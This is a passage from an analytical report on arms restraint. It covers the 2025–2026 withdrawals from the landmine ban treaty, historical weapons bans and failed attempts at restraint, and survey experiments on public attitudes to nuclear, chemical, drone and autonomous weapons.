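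Petrova (2016), in *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement*, treats this as rhetorical entrapment, but adds that ministers also wanted credit for Britain rescuing a treaty it had been spoiling. The timing supports this account, since the last concession came in the middle of the negotiations, not after a new military review.

Military value still mattered. Former British commanders had publicly backed a ban, and an army trying to win over civilians in Afghanistan had reasons to avoid leaving bomblets in their fields. Campaigners trapped the government over a weapon it could do without. To protect an alliance it could not give up, the government joined other American allies in insisting on a clause that let them go on fighting alongside countries that used cluster munitions.

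### Five governments leave

The five withdrawals began with military advice. In November 2024 Finland's defence commander suggested reconsidering mines, and its prime minister told Nordic and Baltic colleagues that there was "a serious discussion" about them at home. Estonia's prime minister said his country was "following the Finnish lead", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. The five governments announced their decisions in spring 2025, and each withdrawal took effect six months after the country notified the UN. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) gives the notification dates.

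| State | Full member since | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

At least 22 other members expressed deep concern, as did more than a hundred Nobel laureates and the UN secretary-general, but none of the five withdrawing states reversed its decision. Finland's parliament approved the withdrawal by 157 votes to 18, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift* (2025). Defence Minister Antti Häkkänen called mines a defensive weapon that particularly suited Finnish terrain. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025.

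In *From expendable to indispensable?* (2026), a study for the Swedish defence research agency FOI, Anna Savolainen asks why Finland came to see mines as expendable and then as necessary. She finds several causes, including political shifts in the United States and Finland, and Finland's demographic and economic conditions. The most important was that the Finns reassessed Russian strategy and tactics after watching the war in Ukraine.

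A military that expected a fast armoured attack could reasonably value anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows, over antipersonnel mines. Russia's infantry assaults in Ukraine made antipersonnel mines look more useful. According to Ukrinform's *Finland plans to produce anti-personnel mines*, Häkkänen said the war had shown that infantry was still very relevant and that drones had not replaced traditional weapons. Population also matters, because a country with fewer young conscripts has fewer soldiers to watch a long border.

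Savolainen's mention of American politics is also relevant to Majamaa's explanation. Finland had accepted a military risk by joining the mine ban treaty, partly to belong to a strong international community. It joined NATO in 2023, but then had to wonder how dependable its largest ally would be. Finland could now leave the treaty out of the same concern for security that had led it to join.

Finnish politicians discussed the treaty almost entirely as a matter of security and freedom of action, while Swedish ones also argued about civilians, law and the environment. The Finnish government did not dispute the moral case. The Ministry for Foreign Affairs' announcement of the withdrawal, *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, affirms the country's commitment to the convention's humanitarian objectives. Finland also remains bound by older rules on mines, and the Lieber Institute's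 *Finland, Territorial Security, and Anti-personnel Mines* (2024) lists the CCW's mine protocol among them. Finland has thus returned to the position that the campaign attacked in the 1990s, that a disciplined army can use mines responsibly.

Finland is acting on that position quickly. Defence Industry Europe's *Finnish Defence Forces initiate anti-personnel landmine procurement and training* reports that the armed forces began buying mines and preparing to train with them once the withdrawal took effect. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) describes plans to restart domestic production. The army had destroyed about a million mines after joining the treaty, so the planned stock would roughly replace them.

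### Ukraine's claimed suspension

Ukraine, which ratified the treaty in 2005, could not leave in the same way. A member can withdraw with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. Counter-IED Report records that President Volodymyr Zelenskiy signed a decree to leave in June 2025, citing Russian tactics. In July the government instead announced that it was suspending its obligations for the rest of the war.

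Speakers at the launch of the 2025 Landmine Monitor, the ICBL's yearly survey, rejected Ukraine's claim that it can suspend the treaty. According to UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), they argued that the words "under any circumstances" plainly cover war, and that the treaty permits no reservations or unilateral exemptions. The other five states had left legally because they were at peace. Canada, the treaty's original sponsor, also rejects Ukraine's claim.

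The legal objection is strong, but accepting it would be very hard for a country under invasion. Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia's mass use of mines has given the aggressor "an asymmetric advantage". The ministry is appealing to reciprocity, which the Geneva Protocol's members had protected with their reservations and the Ottawa Convention's drafters deliberately left out. Ukraine also has more reason than most to know what mines do. Its own mine action platform reported in February 2026 that about 132,000 square kilometres of its land, nearly a quarter of the country, might be contaminated.

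### Do mines still have a use?

In November 2025, Tollefsen and Evans responded to the withdrawals by arguing that the five governments have misread modern war. Drones and other sensors now monitor ground that once needed a minefield, and precision weapons can hit whoever crosses it. An army can redirect these systems within minutes, unlike mines, which stay in place. Attackers can also clear a path through mines faster than before, using explosive charges and remotely operated machines. Marshes and soft ground already hinder an invader along parts of Russia's border, and snow or flooding can shift mines or stop them working.

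Their most direct evidence comes from Ukraine. They cite analyses of the first 1,000 days of the war by Russia's defence ministry and Norway's defence research establishment, and say that neither gives significant evidence that antipersonnel mines brought a measurable advantage. However, they add that reports on the war rarely distinguish antipersonnel mines from anti-vehicle ones. Without that distinction, an analyst can't show whether antipersonnel mines helped or were useless.

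Their argument about cost is weaker. They compare commercial surveillance equipment, at around 2,000 dollars, with an American artillery shell that scatters mines, priced at 4,490 dollars in 1985 and about 13,500 dollars today. The two do different jobs, and a Finnish factory could make much simpler mines. They are more convincing on "smart" mines, which are supposed to destroy or disable themselves. Some always fail to do so, and soldiers and civilians therefore have to treat the whole field as live.

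The ICRC has opposed antipersonnel mines for three decades, and Finland's army wants them back, so neither is a neutral judge. Tollefsen and Evans ask governments to publish rigorous assessments of what the mines would achieve. Such assessments would help because the public case for withdrawal has relied heavily on the general danger from Russia. That danger makes effective weapons more valuable, but it isn't evidence that the mines are effective.

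### American policy since Ottawa

American policy has changed with the president. Barack Obama limited the use of antipersonnel mines to Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. In November 2024 Biden agreed to supply such mines to Ukraine, which was still a member of the treaty. Trump returned to office two months later. The United States still has not joined the treaty, so no treaty prevents a president from reversing the policy again.

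### The members that stayed

Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 166 members before the five exits took effect. Global Rift gives 162 in December 2026, so at least one more country must have joined. No member outside Russia's neighbourhood has left. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and Croatia declared its land clear in March 2026. But Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and attributes the toll to new use, production and acquisition.

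The figure of 162 is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of these states have no enemy army near their borders and lose almost nothing by keeping a promise not to use mines. Norway is a more informative case because it also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, yet it stayed. It had helped to lead the campaign, hosted the negotiations in Oslo and ratified in 1998, so a government that left would have had to disown one of the country's best-known achievements. Norway also probably needs mines less than Finland does, because its border with Russia is short and lies in the far north, where an invader has less to gain.

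All five states that left had become full members after most of the eventual membership. That fits Price's distinction between persuaded governments and emulators, since a government that joined because others had joined has less reason to stay once its neighbours start to leave together. But the danger from Russia may explain both why these states joined late and why they left. Five cases and Norway are too few to separate the two explanations.

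The withdrawals are strong evidence against the idea that moral argument had made mines taboo for these governments. The governments weighed the advantages of mines and openly decided in favour of them. They did not wait to be invaded, as a state would if it regarded mines as a last resort. However, they did not leave until three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and they did so lawfully, with notice, unlike the Soviet Union with its germ weapons.

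The appeal to self-interest failed in the same five countries. Campaigners had told governments that mines hardly worked, which made it much easier for ministers to sign the treaty in the 1990s. But a government that had given up mines because its generals called them useless had a reason to take them back if a war persuaded the generals that mines worked.

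## What the six historical cases have in common and where they differ

Russia's invasion of Ukraine made mines look useful again to governments that had given them up. Of the other five technologies, only gas has clearly looked useful again after governments gave it up.

| Case | Who held it | How useful it seemed | Main appeal to self-interest | Main appeal to morality | Who changed, and when | Evidence of private reasoning | When usefulness or threat rose |
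|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Major armies | Promising in 1915, marginal for modern armies by 1991 | Fear of retaliation | Gas is cruel and uncivilised | United States, 1991 | Churchill dismissed the moral objection in 1944; his chiefs feared retaliation | Several armies used gas, mostly on enemies without protection |
| Biological weapons | American and Soviet militaries | Slow and unpredictable | Nuclear weapons deter better | Disease could endanger all mankind | United States, 1969 | Military and political reasons, and one moral question that nobody took up | No test for the United States; the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
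| Recombinant DNA | A few laboratories | Valuable for research, later for medicine | Researchers' own safety and freedom | Strangers should not bear the risk | Scientists, 1974 | Worry about accidents in 1974, and about liability and legislation in 1975 | Rules loosened as profits grew and the danger looked smaller |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Chemical companies | Profitable until substitutes appeared | Fewer skin cancers, and a market for substitutes | Duties to other peoples and future generations | United States, 1978 and 1987; European Community, by 1990 | American officials argued about costs, lawsuits and American deaths | No test, because substitutes took over |
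| Blinding lasers | United States, with China selling a model | Marginal | Protecting American troops' eyes | Blinding a person for life is cruel | United States, 1995 | Mostly remarks to the press, which mention both unease and the lack of a military need | No test; lasers became useful against drones, which the ban allows |
| Antipersonnel mines | Most armies | Standard equipment that some officers came to doubt | Mines hamper and injure the army that lays them | Mines maim civilians long after a war | Canada, 1996; Britain, 1997 | Mostly public letters and speeches | Five states bordering Russia left the treaty |

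### Patterns and exceptions

Governments rarely gave up a weapon they thought they needed at the time. Finland came closest to doing so when it joined the mine ban, apparently for its standing abroad, while still believing that its defence depended on mines. Britain's army also wanted to keep mines in 1997, but Britain faced no imminent invasion.

Low usefulness was not enough to make a government stop, however. American officials gave up germ weapons and blinding lasers only after publicity forced them to defend programmes that few of them had examined. Publicity therefore explains the timing of these decisions better than usefulness does. Usefulness better explains what governments refused to give up, such as nerve gas and tear gas under Nixon, the Pentagon's laser rangefinders, and mines in Korea under Clinton.

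Most of the states that gave something up also had another way to do the same job. The United States had nuclear weapons when it renounced biological weapons, and it had precise conventional weapons when it renounced chemical weapons. DuPont expected to sell its customers a substitute for CFCs. Finland gave itself years to buy replacements for its landmines.

The Soviet Union is the main exception to any simple rule about usefulness. It expanded its germ weapons programme despite the drawbacks that had persuaded Washington to give up its own. Two governments can look at similar facts and disagree about whether a weapon is useful.

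Self-interest looks strongest for germ weapons and ozone, the cases with the fullest private records. The evidence for mines and lasers, where morality looks strongest, consists mostly of public statements and the accounts of people who wanted a ban. Campaigners may have mattered more in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended, but the moral explanation may also look better in these cases because historians have seen less of what officials told one another.

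### When restraint is desirable and feasible

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) gives the most developed general account, using past weapons agreements to judge which military uses of AI states might limit. Scharre and Lamberth argue that a state finds arms control desirable when a weapon's "perceived horribleness" outweighs its military value. They consider an agreement feasible when states can draw a clear line, keep to it in practice, and see whether others do the same, and when only a few countries need to take part. They build on two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both consider a weapon's effectiveness arguably the most important influence on whether states will regulate it. Crootof thinks public opinion can matter but is "far from decisive".

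This account fits lasers very well, since the weapon had little value and the rule was narrow. It fits mines less well. Mines were cheap and almost any army could use them, so a ban needed a great many members, and it had no inspectors. More than 160 states joined anyway. Most of them had little to lose by joining, which made up for the practical difficulties.

A military threat can quickly change whether restraint serves a state's interests. Japan's rulers let guns fall almost out of use for about 250 years while no foreign enemy threatened them. Henry VIII of England restricted gun ownership to the rich in 1523, then opened it to all men and boys over fifteen when he went to war with France twenty years later.

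The account is less helpful for separating self-interest from morality, because "horribleness" covers both. It includes disgust at bullets that leave glass in a wound, fear of missiles that might start a war by mistake, and rulers' fear of losing power when crossbows let a peasant kill a knight. The two motives can also be hard to separate in practice. In the First World War, enemy outrage at Germany's saw-toothed bayonet gave German soldiers a selfish reason to want it gone, and Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing prisoners who carried one.

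Scharre and Lamberth also list 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient India to 2008, with a motive and an outcome for each. The result is surprising when we count only the attempts for which they give a single kind of motive and leave out two with unknown outcomes.

| Motive | Attempts | Largely successful | Partial or temporary | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing soldiers unnecessary suffering | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
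| Reducing civilian casualties | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Limiting arms races or keeping the strategic balance stable | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

Rules to protect civilians did worst, although they should have done best if sympathy decided these matters. They probably did worst because they asked more of armies. Ordinary bullets can do nearly everything exploding ones can, but a rule against bombing cities or sinking merchant ships puts valuable targets out of reach. Scharre and Lamberth prefer another explanation, that complete bans last better than rules about when an army may use a weapon. The two rules that succeeded in protecting civilians, the bans on mines and cluster munitions, were complete bans. Both explanations fit the figures, and eight attempts are too few to choose between them.

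The motives are also open to dispute. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the 1993 chemical weapons treaty to purely humanitarian motives, although its American supporters argued mostly from self-interest. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a study by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, attributes the chemical and biological bans to both humanitarian concern and a strategic wish to stop the weapons from spreading. The list also dates from 2022, before five states left the mine treaty.

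### Early rules, inspections and leadership

Timing may explain some of the variation. Before a weapon enters service, no regiment or factory depends on it, so states give up less by banning it. But campaigners have no victims to show, and nobody knows how the technology will develop. The Red Cross made up for the lack of laser victims with its picture of gassed soldiers, but the delegates who banned gas shells in 1899 could not foresee that Germany would release gas from cylinders.

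Advocates of early rules reply that even an imperfect rule gives later negotiators something to build on. Bullets are their best example. In 1868 Russia persuaded other European governments to renounce small exploding bullets. When British troops later adopted bullets that expand in the body, critics said they broke the spirit of that promise, and the 1899 conference banned them over British objections. Britain accepted the ban by 1907 because it was worried about its reputation, although some of its officers still wanted the bullets. That concern seems to have outweighed the usefulness of a weapon already in service, which is unusual. But the governments that had pressed for the ban were also acting in their own interest, since they expected it to hurt mainly Britain.

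Almost nothing could count against this argument, because any later success would confirm it and any failure might still become a success. States first restricted bombing from the air in 1899 and did not agree on general rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977, by which time bombers had killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. States also restrained their use of CFCs, germ weapons and mines despite starting late.

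Many states have accepted weapons bans that don't provide for inspections. Among the bans in the six cases, only the 1993 chemical treaty sends inspectors to its members. The laser protocol has no inspections, but Guide to Humanitarian Law reports that 110 of the CCW's 127 members had joined it by July 2024. A state doesn't have to check on its rivals if it would be better off without the weapon whatever they do, and Nixon's advisers mostly saw biological weapons this way.

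Inspection matters much more when both sides value the weapon. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspectors on the ground, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles and space rockets had different designs and launch sites. American satellites could tell them apart, and the two governments agreed on limits without inspectors, though neither had become more trusting or more moral.

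A great power's leadership helped in three of the cases. The United States gave up germ weapons before the 1972 convention, CFCs in most aerosols before the Montreal Protocol, and blinding lasers shortly before the Vienna conference finished its work. Each time, it had already accepted much of what it was asking of others. The mine ban spread without the United States, Russia or China, so a treaty can succeed without great powers. But such a treaty leaves out the states most likely to fight large wars.

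Great powers can also lead efforts to restrain a technology when they want to keep it for themselves. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports the argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from anyone else.

### Four attempts that failed

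All six cases ended in some restraint, which makes them a biased sample. A moral campaign before every success would prove little if equally strong campaigns also came before failures. Comparing the six cases with four failures helps correct for this bias.

Governments repeatedly condemned the bombing of cities before the Second World War, and the League of Nations did so unanimously in 1938. When war broke out the next year, President Roosevelt asked each government to promise not to bomb civilians as long as its opponents did the same, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw, but Germany and Britain officially limited their attacks on each other to military targets until August 1940, when German bombers got lost at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and both air forces were soon attacking cities deliberately.

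Scharre and Lamberth attribute the collapse of restraint in bombing in 1940 to accident, anger and an unclear rule. "No gas" was a simple rule, whereas aircraft of the time could not reliably hit a factory without also hitting the streets around it. This explains how restraint collapsed, but Britain had also built a bomber force because its air commanders believed that bombing could break civilian morale. Hugh Trenchard, as head of the Royal Air Force, had put the effect on morale at twenty times the physical effect, apparently with no evidence. An air force that expected this much from bombing had more reason to use its bombers than an army with doubts about gas had to use its gas shells.

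Submarines were an even harder case because obeying the law was close to suicidal. A warship had to warn a merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it, but a submarine on the surface was easy to ram or shell and had no room for survivors. German captains mostly obeyed at the start of the First World War. But in May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* without warning, killing more than a thousand people, 128 of them American. The United States protested in the name of "fairness, reason, justice, and humanity". After another sinking and another protest, Germany told its captains to spare passenger ships, presumably to keep the Americans out of the war. Germany dropped the limits in January 1917, hoping that sinking everything would break the stalemate. Governments reaffirmed the old law in 1930 and 1936, but the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against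 Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

Both of those failures involved moral appeals, but in 1946 the United States appealed to survival. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). His plan would have put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international authority, but it was never adopted. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that several causes would each have been enough to defeat it. Many American officials thought the bomb gave them leverage over Moscow and expected to keep their monopoly for years. Soviet leaders saw foreign inspectors as a threat to their security, but Washington would not have felt safe without them.

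The order of the steps made matters worse. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources before the United States opened up its own programme. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that this asked the Soviets to reveal the only two things they could bargain with, their scientific progress and their ore, before the Americans decided whether to continue. According to the research that Hatz reviews, Moscow saw the whole plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

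Baruch's warning was grave, but the Soviet Union still tested its first bomb in 1949. The decision rule for weapons shows why such a warning could fail. His speech was about L, the loss a state suffers if its rivals have the weapon. It did not raise q, the degree to which one side's restraint would make the other abstain. Suppose L is 200, ten times the value in the earlier example, but q is only 0.02. Then qL is 4, which is less than a benefit of 10. Fear of a rival's bomb may even raise the benefit of having one's own.

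Campaigners for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons returned to moral arguments. Project Ploughshares attributes their success to shifting the debate from deterrence to what the weapons do to people, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states joined the treaty. The campaigners used methods similar to those of the campaign against mines, and their evidence showed worse suffering. Scharre and Lamberth argue that states gave up gas but kept nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering, because nuclear weapons are uniquely effective. The treaty's supporters may hope that stigma will build slowly, as it did with gas, but so far they have mainly persuaded governments that had no nuclear weapons to give up.

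### How common restraint is

States have often held back from nuclear weapons too. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), a survey by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, finds that governments abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had undertaken or considered. In 1960 John F. Kennedy feared that as many as twenty countries might be able to build the bomb within four years. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a compilation of excerpts, gives alliances as one reason why so few did. NATO members and Japan could go without a weapon of enormous value because they could rely on American protection. Some governments did not stop by choice. The UN had Iraq's programme dismantled after the 1991 Gulf War, and Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007.

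Maas's other examples include radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and Edward Teller's idea for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Governments dropped some such projects because they looked unworkable or too expensive, and others because they duplicated another technology or because agencies quarrelled. Maas sees genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases". Even those were not all moral decisions, since a government can care about its standing for selfish reasons.

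Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens. A weapon that nobody built leaves few records, and later observers tend to assume it would never have worked. This is a fair correction, but his list can't show how common restraint is. It includes delays that nobody chose, such as the five thousand years weavers went without the flying shuttle. It also leaves out the technologies that governments could have restrained and didn't.

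### What ten cases can establish about cause

One clear failure is enough to refute the claim that a kind of argument always works. The nuclear ban treaty shows that even strong moral campaigns can fail, and the Baruch Plan shows that warnings of shared destruction can too. The ozone case shows that a government can restrain a technology mainly for its own benefit. None of the ten cases clearly shows a state giving up, on moral grounds alone, a weapon it believed it needed. This suggests that states don't do so, but ten cases can't prove it.

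The six cases cannot show how much each appeal contributed. They are not independent, since the United States played a large part in nearly all of them and the stigma on gas helped the campaigns against lasers and mines. All four failures involved weapons that governments prized, which makes usefulness look more decisive than it might in a random sample. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the well-documented Baruch Plan is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They advise learning from how officials reasoned and relying less on the outcome.

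Choices the same governments made at nearly the same time are better evidence, because much else stayed constant. Nixon renounced biological weapons and kept chemical weapons on the same morning. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned blinding lasers at a conference where they could not agree on mines. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities but did not use gas on them. Each time, governments kept the weapon they expected to be more useful. Concern for victims does not explain why they banned lasers when they could not agree on mines, since mines were maiming far more people.

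These comparisons don't explain why governments faced the choice when they did, and publicity and moral pressure probably had their largest effect on that timing. The best test of whether morality did more than affect the timing would be internal papers from the Pentagon in the summer of 1995, and from the Canadian and British governments over the next two years. If officials argued about cruelty among themselves, moral conviction probably helped decide the outcome too.

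## Experiments on which arguments change minds

In the summer of 1995 Pentagon officials were hearing arguments about cruelty, military need and Chinese exports all at once. Even with complete files, historians can't be sure what the officials would have done without one of those arguments. A survey experiment can make that kind of comparison, but with ordinary people. Researchers write several versions of a question, perhaps one with a moral argument, one with a practical argument and one with neither, and a computer randomly assigns each person a version. If enough people take part, the groups start out nearly alike in age, politics and everything else, so a large difference in their answers almost certainly comes from the wording. For example, if 60 percent of the people who read no argument approve of a policy, and 53 percent of those who read a legal objection do, the objection lowered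 approval by seven points.

Most participants in the experiments on weapons have been ordinary Americans who spent a few minutes on an imaginary crisis. They had no intelligence reports, no colleagues to convince and no responsibility for the outcome, so their answers are better evidence of how an argument affects people than of what a government would do.

### Nuclear strikes and military advantage

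*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested whether Americans treat nuclear weapons as taboo, which would mean opposing their use whatever the odds of success. Participants chose between a nuclear and a conventional attack on an al-Qaeda affiliate, and the experiment varied how likely the conventional attack was to succeed. When both were equally likely to work, about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike was only half as likely to work, about half did. The paper concludes that the public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and mostly judges them by military utility.

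*Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) found much stronger resistance. In January 2023, the researchers showed 1,046 American adults ten pairs of possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory during a war with Japan. They randomly and independently varied the target country, the weapon, the number of deaths and the chance of success, so they could estimate how much each one changed approval on a scale from 1 to 5.

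| Change in the strike | Change in approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional weapons | +0.06 |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional weapons | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional weapons | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional weapons | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional weapons | −0.91 |
| A 95 percent chance of success instead of 65 percent | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
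| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

Switching to a nuclear weapon lowered approval about five times as much as the better odds of success raised it. When people had to choose between a nuclear strike with a 95 percent chance of success and a non-nuclear one with a 65 percent chance, 76 percent chose the non-nuclear strike. Allison and colleagues call casualties the strongest influence, and their participants also said that casualties influenced them most. But in these figures, using a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon lowers approval more than an increase from some deaths to a massive number does.

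The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their seemingly conflicting results. China and Russia could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but al-Qaeda could not. Participants in the 2023 experiment also had several alternatives to nuclear weapons, each with at least a 65 percent chance of success. People may reject a nuclear weapon that offers only a modest advantage but accept one when the alternatives will probably fail.

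The aversion in the newer experiment is less clearly moral. Allison and colleagues think it is mostly moral, because about 87 percent of participants expected China to retaliate whether the United States used conventional or chemical weapons. But the researchers asked how likely a counterattack was, not how bad it would be, and a nuclear reply would be far worse than a conventional one. Participants may also have taken "a massive amount" of deaths to mean a larger number when the weapon was nuclear. Allison and colleagues report that the main reason people gave in the 2013 study for opposing nuclear use was fear of a precedent that would lead to nuclear attacks on the United States, which is a self-interested reason.

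Governments may also overestimate how harshly people in friendly countries would judge them. Schwartz (2024) quotes NSC-68, a secret American policy paper of 1950, which predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union but that more people in Western Europe would doubt it was just. Experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, varied which country used the bomb. Between 37 and 54 percent of participants supported nuclear use even when a foreign country was responsible, and support was no lower for an ally's attack than for their own government's. None of the imaginary targets had nuclear weapons, so participants had little reason to fear retaliation.

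### Hidden support for gas

People who are asked about chemical weapons may condemn them because they know they are supposed to. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2021), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, addressed this problem with list experiments, which hide each participant's opinion. Half the participants see a list of, say, four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list plus a statement in favour of using chemical weapons. In an invented example, if the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, then about 30 percent of the second group agreed with the extra statement. The researchers then compare that percentage with the answers to a direct question.

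In three such experiments, between 10 and 17 percent of Americans misreported their views on using chemical weapons when asked directly. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy warns that, because voting is also secret, people who hide their support for gas from an interviewer could still back a president who proposed to use it. A sudden threat could bring that support into the open, much as the attacks of September 2001 led the Bush administration to weaken the norm against torture. But people would not hide their views if the stigma had no force. It changes what they say in public, just as it leads governments that use gas to deny it.

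The best evidence about soldiers comes from the army's 1944 survey of a representative sample of enlisted men in Hawaii. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* reports that 91 percent accepted the use of gas against Japan in some form, but only 24 percent wanted the United States to use it first. The other 67 percent wanted it only in retaliation, which the Geneva Protocol's reservations allowed its members. Most of the men surveyed therefore believed in reciprocity, even in a total war against an enemy that had already used gas in China.

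The army had exposed some of the men to tear gas in basic training, and these men were less willing than the others to use chemical weapons. The army did this to teach them to cope with gas, not to test its effect on their opinions, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If the brief exposure did change their minds, it had an effect that laws and speeches had not had on the others. It could have made them sorry for the victims or afraid of becoming victims themselves.

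### Legal and practical criticism of drone strikes

In 2013 the United States was using armed drones against suspected terrorists in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and most Americans approved. For *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes* (2016), Kreps and Wallace surveyed about 2,000 American adults that September to compare criticisms of the policy directly. Some read no argument. Others read an argument from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the United Nations or a human rights group about whether the strikes worked, violated other countries' sovereignty, or did enough to protect civilians.

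*International law and US public support for drone strikes*, the researchers' summary in OpenGlobalRights, reports that each of two legal criticisms lowered approval of the strikes by 6 to 8 points. Criticism of the strikes' effectiveness had about half that effect, and the government's arguments had very little. These results count against the view that only practical arguments work on questions of security. The effect of the legal criticisms was modest, though the researchers point out that it would have made the country much more evenly divided.

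The design leaves some doubt about why the government failed to persuade people. The Joint Chiefs always defended the strikes, and the other two speakers always attacked them. People may have distrusted the generals, or they may have already known the case for drones. openDemocracy's *When it comes to drones do Americans really care about international law* also objects that nobody asked participants to compare drones with other options, and that the experiment doesn't explain why they cared about the law. A complaint about civilian deaths is moral whether or not it mentions a treaty. But the criticism about sovereignty also worked, and sovereignty has less to do with suffering, so legality itself probably mattered somewhat.

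Later work supports this. *International approval shapes public perceptions of drone warfare* (Hanchett, 2022) reports a Cornell survey in which strikes gained support when a body such as the UN had approved them. France asks for that approval, but the United States usually does not. In a survey from March 2021, Lushenko (2022) found that people combine several moral norms, so their judgment depends on both why a government uses drones and how it restrains their use. Dill and Schubiger (2021) compared three standards Americans might use to judge the use of force: military effectiveness, individual rights, and international law. Allison and colleagues report that people's preferences in that study often matched the law even when nobody had mentioned it.

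Moral considerations also influenced opinion on arms exports. Haggerty, Rudolph and Thurner (2026), in *Cross-Country Differences in Citizens‘ Reactions to Arms Transfers*, surveyed about 10,000 people in five NATO countries. Moral considerations weighed most heavily in all five, while security mattered to the public in only some. In both the drone and the export studies, people could act on their moral views with little apparent risk to their own safety. In the nuclear experiments, the risk was explicit, because the alternative to using nuclear weapons was an attack that might fail.

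### What changes people's minds about autonomous weapons

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55 percent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Discussing the survey in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter adds that most military personnel were also opposed and that undecided people leaned towards caution. Campaigners use such results both for publicity and to argue that public revulsion helps to make the weapons unlawful under the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience".

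Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that the revulsion depends on context. In his experiment, support rose when people read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Carpenter objected that these descriptions favoured the weapons, and that researchers who want to measure conscience should not prompt people at all. Horowitz conceded that he had included no description in which autonomous weapons were clearly worse. He had also used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit. But governments that want the weapons will tell voters that they save soldiers' lives, so public opposition that weakens when people hear this gives a ban little protection.

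Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, separately tested three of the usual objections to autonomous weapons. Moral principle seems to matter most to opponents. In polls the paper cites, 66 percent of opponents said that letting machines decide to kill crosses a moral line, 53 percent that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42 percent worried about malfunctions. In June 2022 the researchers gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-approved operation against insurgents in Nigeria, in which the commander could send a drone with a human pilot or one that chose its own target. With no further information, only 7 percent preferred the autonomous drone.

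Other participants also read how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents. When they read that both drones made the same number of mistakes, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone (the number of people who chose it divided by the number who did not) doubled, which raised its share from 7 percent to roughly 13 percent. When they read that the piloted drone made slightly more mistakes, the odds were another ten times higher, and roughly 60 percent chose the autonomous drone. A much larger difference in accuracy had no significant further effect, so a substantial minority still wanted a human to decide.

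The other two objections mattered much less. Promising that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no difference. A month later, the researchers measured how much the same people cared about human dignity, partly by asking about a machine that would execute prisoners. Those who cared more were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many chose it anyway if it was more accurate. In a separate survey, 41 percent thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a pilot to, yet 71 percent saw no difference in dignity. People feel some moral unease about these weapons, but "dignity", a word campaigners and diplomats often use, doesn't describe it well.

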